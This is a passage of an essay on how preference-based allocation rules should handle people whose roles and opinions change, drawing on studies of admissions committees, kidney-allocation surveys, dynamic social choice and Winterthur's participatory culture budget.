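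An admissions rule also affects who will later be on the faculty to defend it. One faculty member in the study by Zhang and colleagues was sympathetic to using GRE scores because she believed that a high score had made up for her low grades when she applied. People whom the test had kept out of academic careers were not on the faculty to describe the opposite experience. Committee members who were once applicants know what applying is like, but usually as applicants who were admitted.

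It is fair to tell a student who is likely to become a professor to accept a strict rule because they will benefit from it later, but this argument is weaker for applicants in general, since those the rule excludes will never benefit. They need a say as applicants, and an office can't assume that its successful former applicants will speak for them.

### Do views change with the role?

Faculty and students may disagree because professors learned something on committees, because professors now have to deal with the consequences of mistakes, or because future professors already thought differently as students. Zhang and colleagues compared different people at one time, so their study can't separate these explanations. A better test would be to question students before and after they served on a committee and compare them with classmates who never served.

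Research on trade unions shows what such a test might need to measure. Hadziabdic and Baccaro used surveys that followed Swiss and British workers over time to distinguish the effect of union membership on political attitudes from selection, in which unions attract people who already agree with them. They found that membership is better understood as a gradual process than as a one-time change. Some attitudes began to change well before people joined. Others changed only after a period of membership, and those changes might not fade when people left.

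If service on a committee worked the same way, a survey taken just before someone's appointment would be too late to record their original view. A reviewer who stepped down might also keep thinking like a reviewer, so it would be a mistake to treat them as an ordinary applicant again. But the comparison is loose, because political attitudes are broader than opinions about an admissions rule.

Illness can change what people value even when they remain patients. *Finding a 'new normal' following acute illness*, a study of frail older people, uses the idea of *response shift*, in which a change in health may lead people to reorder their priorities or to understand one of them differently. For example, someone who once thought of independence as taking long walks may come to think of it as getting dressed without help.

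*Longitudinal Health-Related Values Discussions for Patients Undergoing Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplant* followed patients from before a stem-cell transplant until a year after it. Some of their stated values changed, mostly in the first month, when symptoms were worst. Their descriptions of who they were as people tended to stay the same. The study was qualitative, so it can't show how often such changes occur, but it gives a reason to ask patients at several stages of treatment. Most participants in the kidney survey's small patient group were recipients or their relatives, who may no longer have seen the choices as they did before the transplant.

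A person's later view doesn't automatically deserve more weight than their earlier one. If a new reviewer has learned that students with a certain gap in their preparation usually fail, the later view is better informed. If the reviewer has simply come to dislike the extra work these students create, the staff's vote already represents that interest. Asking for reasons as well as rankings would help an office tell these cases apart.

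### The same question on different days

People also give different answers when neither their role nor the question has changed. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and the facts about them in a different order.

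In the larger of the two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. Participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy questions, but only 86 to 88% of the time on three questions that divided the group. Only five people never changed their answer to any of the six questions.

Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. A window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On the hard questions, they took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. Their answers also varied more when the two patients scored about equally using weights that a program had inferred from each participant's other choices, so people seem to waver when a decision is close for them.

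A one-off survey can therefore seem more precise than it is. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, their answers on two different days will differ 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of the time. In a small group, this can change the result of a vote. If three employees, as in Pittsburgh, usually split two to one on a hard case, and each is 86% consistent, there is a 23% chance that the majority will go the other way on a given day. Random wavering matters less in a large group because much of it cancels out.

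The models that researchers fit to people's answers also vary between sessions. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible cases. Models of two different people, each fitted to all of that person's sessions, agreed on 73%. Models of a simulated person who followed fixed rules agreed on only 89%, so more than half of the disagreement between models of the same person may come from fitting each model to only 60 answers.

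Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers to the repeated questions 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the question. The researchers also measured how consistent each person's answers and fitted models were. The 147 people who were steadier than most on both measures tended to rely increasingly on the fact they considered most important, while the 153 who were less steady on both kept changing how much weight they gave each fact.

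Models fitted to represent individuals had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. In three of four tests, predictions for the least steady group also got worse over time.

People's choices alone don't show whether a change in their answers is worth respecting. Keswani and colleagues point out that someone who starts to rely on a single fact may be tired, or may have worked out what matters. A designer who wants to keep an old model could dismiss any new answer as noise. It would be fairer to show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by, though some may reasonably reply that the case is too close to decide.

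### A voting rule for changing opinions

*Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences* (Parkes and Procaccia, 2013) proposed a voting theory for groups whose opinions keep changing. Its example is MoveOn, an American advocacy group with millions of members that chooses one cause after another. Campaigning for a cause changes what members think of it, which should affect the next choice.

They model this as a *Markov decision process*, a standard way to plan a series of choices under uncertainty. The state is a list of everyone's current rankings. After the group chooses an option, each person's ranking may change, with probabilities that depend on that person's present ranking and the option chosen. A voting rule specifies what to choose in every state. The designer also defines a reward *R* for each choice in each state, and a program looks for the rule that maximises the expected total,

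$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where *s* is the state, *a* is the choice and *γ* is the discount factor, 0.9 in the example of applicants and reviewers.

If eighteen people each rank three policies, there are 6¹⁸ possible states, or about 100 trillion. Parkes and Procaccia reduce this number by grouping people whose opinions change in the same way into types and counting only how many people of each type hold each ranking. If the staff, applicants and former applicants were three types, about 19 million states would remain.

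Maximising total reward over time can lead to a rule that overrides what most people want now. Suppose 60% of a group prefers B and 40% prefers A, and the reward is the share of people who get their favourite. Choosing B leaves opinions unchanged, so always choosing it earns 0.6 a year, or 6 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. Choosing A once would convert everybody to A. That earns 0.4 this year and 1 in every later year, for a discounted total of 9.4, so the program would choose A despite the majority's current preference for B.

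Parkes and Procaccia let the designer forbid this by restricting the program to rules that meet chosen conditions in every state, such as picking any option that a majority prefers to each alternative. In the example, this condition forces the choice of B and reduces the total from 9.4 to 6. Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, discuss cases in which standard conditions of this kind prevent the best long-run outcome. The lower total is a real loss only if satisfaction should count even when the decision itself produced it. In a welfare office or a university, where officials would be shaping the opinions of people they have power over, the condition seems worth imposing despite the lower total.

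Parkes and Procaccia's theory is not ready for use with people who change roles. They assume that the designer already knows how opinions change, and they leave open how to handle people joining or departing. Their main results also use rewards that stay the same when any two people swap rankings, so views can't be weighted by role, although they say the algorithm doesn't strictly need a restriction this strong.

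### Priority for people who once donated

An office can also write a rule that takes account of a person's earlier role, without giving that person more votes. For example, someone who donated a kidney may later need one, and American kidney policy gave such patients priority at the time of the 2022 survey.

Survey participants generally supported giving priority to former living donors. According to Larkin, they ranked these donors ahead of people who had waited 10 to 15 years, but behind patients in medical emergencies and patients who were very hard to match. In their comments, some said that donors had earned a place. Others thought that priority encouraged people to donate, which would help everyone on the list. One pointed out that the earlier donation might be the reason the person now needed a kidney.

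A living donor had heard before donating that donors who later needed a transplant would move to the top of the list, and considered it bad faith to lower donors' priority now. Another commenter, who wanted a very high priority for children, made the same point about people who had already donated.

The promise should limit how much a new survey can change the rule. If opinion turned against priority for donors, OPTN could fairly reduce it for future donors, who would know the new terms before they decided. Reducing it for past donors would be harder to defend, since they can't take their kidneys back. Still, one participant thought it unfair that former donors came before people who had waited longer and might be more likely to die. Several participants suggested asking the donor to let a sicker patient go first, which would keep the promise and give the donor a chance to be generous.

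### Two kinds of vote for one person in Winterthur

People can also be unsure which role they should vote in. Each year in the Swiss city of Winterthur, a culture committee of residents chosen by lottery distributes roughly CHF 400,000 to local projects. In 2024 the committee awarded half the money by individual votes and the other half after group discussion. Several members didn't know whether to support projects they personally liked or to judge on behalf of the city.

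*Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes how the 2025 committee separated choosing aims from judging projects. Members first agreed on eight aims, such as bringing people together or supporting newcomers to the cultural scene. On the day of the decision, small groups gave projects points for how well they served each aim. Each member then divided 20 personal points among at least three projects.

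A program turned both sets of points into spending power. If *B* is the budget, *r* the share reserved for the aims, *n* the number of voters and *w* the weight of an aim, then

$$b_{\text{person}} = \frac{(1-r)B}{n}, \qquad b_{\text{aim}} = r\,B\,w$$

The members set *r* themselves. Their proposals ranged from 20% to 80% and averaged 49.5%, so they settled on half. With CHF 380,000 and 36 voters, each person controlled about CHF 5,300. The most important aim, arousing curiosity and learning, had 19% of the weight, which gave it about CHF 36,000. The program funded a project only if the people and aims supporting it could together cover its cost, and it charged them in proportion to their support. A travelling puppet theatre that asked for CHF 14,893 was funded this way, although neither the personal votes nor the group points would have been enough alone.

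The committee funded 43 projects. Yang and Scheurer calculate that funding the projects with the most points until the money ran out would have supported 35 projects using personal votes alone, or 33 using group points alone. Both the ballots and the counting method differ in this comparison, so we can't tell from it how much combining the roles contributed. Much of the increase may come from using a counting method that takes cost into account.

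The two votes were also not fully separate. Members saw the group results before they cast their personal votes, and were much more likely to support projects that several other groups had backed. But one member dropped every project that already had a very high group score, and another stopped giving personal votes to the projects they cared about most. These are sensible ways to use limited points, but they mean that the personal votes did not simply record personal taste. Of the 32 members who answered a survey afterwards, 30 were satisfied or fairly satisfied with their opportunities to take part in the selection.

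A similar method could help former applicants who now review, but it could also hide what they think. Suppose each of the three in the earlier example filled in one ballot as an applicant (C, B, A) and another as a reviewer (A, B, C), with half a vote for each. The totals would be 1.1 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.9 for C, the same as if they had not voted. The totals would not reflect their own considered ranking, which puts B first. Asking for two answers is a good way to learn how a role affects someone's view, but an office should also ask for their overall judgement.

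### How long an answer should count

Delgado and colleagues describe the preferences that a project collects as a "snapshot" of people's values at one time, and warn that models built from them can become outdated. One practitioner they interviewed, who had worked on a system for allocating resources, compared the work to "trying to hit a moving target". Participants who at first wanted resources close to home started to think about poverty and income as they compared cases, and by the end many had different priorities.

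A model of a group can also go out of date because its members leave. Another practitioner worked on a platform with hundreds of thousands of members, of whom only a few hundred were available for matching at any time. In the example of applicants and reviewers, 46% of the reviewers at the time of a survey would be applicants three years later, and 12% of the applicants would be reviewers. Even if nobody had changed their mind, the old reviewers' models would no longer represent the current reviewers. An office can correct this with little effort by updating its list of members each year and asking only the newcomers for their views.

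Finding out whether existing members have changed their minds takes more care because of the ordinary variation from day to day. An office could ask the same hard questions twice in one month and again a year later. Let *d* be the share of answers that differ within the month, and *c* the share of a person's usual answers that have really reversed over the year. The share that differ after a year is then

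$$D = d + c\,(1 - 2d)$$

If 24% of answers differ within the month and 40% differ after a year, *c* is about 31%. That would justify a new survey, but having only 26% of answers differ after a year would not. The formula assumes that people waver as much after the change as before it.

The wording and order of the questions must stay the same too. *How stable are moral judgements?*, a study of doctors' attitudes to patients who are partly responsible for their own illness, repeated its main questions in three survey years, but in 2014 it placed three scenarios before those questions, which might explain any change in the answers that year. The study also separates doctors who replied in all three years from those who didn't, because the profession's average can stay the same while individuals change in opposite directions.

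Repeated surveys take up people's time, and those who keep answering may differ from those who stop. More than 1,400 people took part in the study by Keswani and colleagues, but only 132 completed all five sessions and passed every attention check. A short yearly survey of close cases would take less time than a full repeat and focus on the questions where answers vary most. Asking about each close case on three days and keeping the majority answer would also reduce noise. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, and their answers on different days are independent, this would cut the chance of recording their less usual answer from 14% to 5%.

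The weights between groups set how much power each group has, so they need a different kind of review from measurements of people's opinions. If the weights had an expiry date, the admissions office would have to justify them again. Winterthur does something similar by letting each new committee choose its own aims and weights. The 2025 committee published its aims in the call for projects, so artists knew them before applying. An admissions office would need to give longer notice because applicants may spend years preparing, and it could judge each year's applicants by the rule it had announced to them.

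Weights with an expiry date also need a default that applies if the groups haven't agreed on new ones by then. If the old weights continue, the group they favour can keep its advantage by refusing to agree. If the default is equal weights, any group that would gain from them has a reason to stall. Decision makers usually control the timetable, so a default that gives them less influence than they have now is safer.
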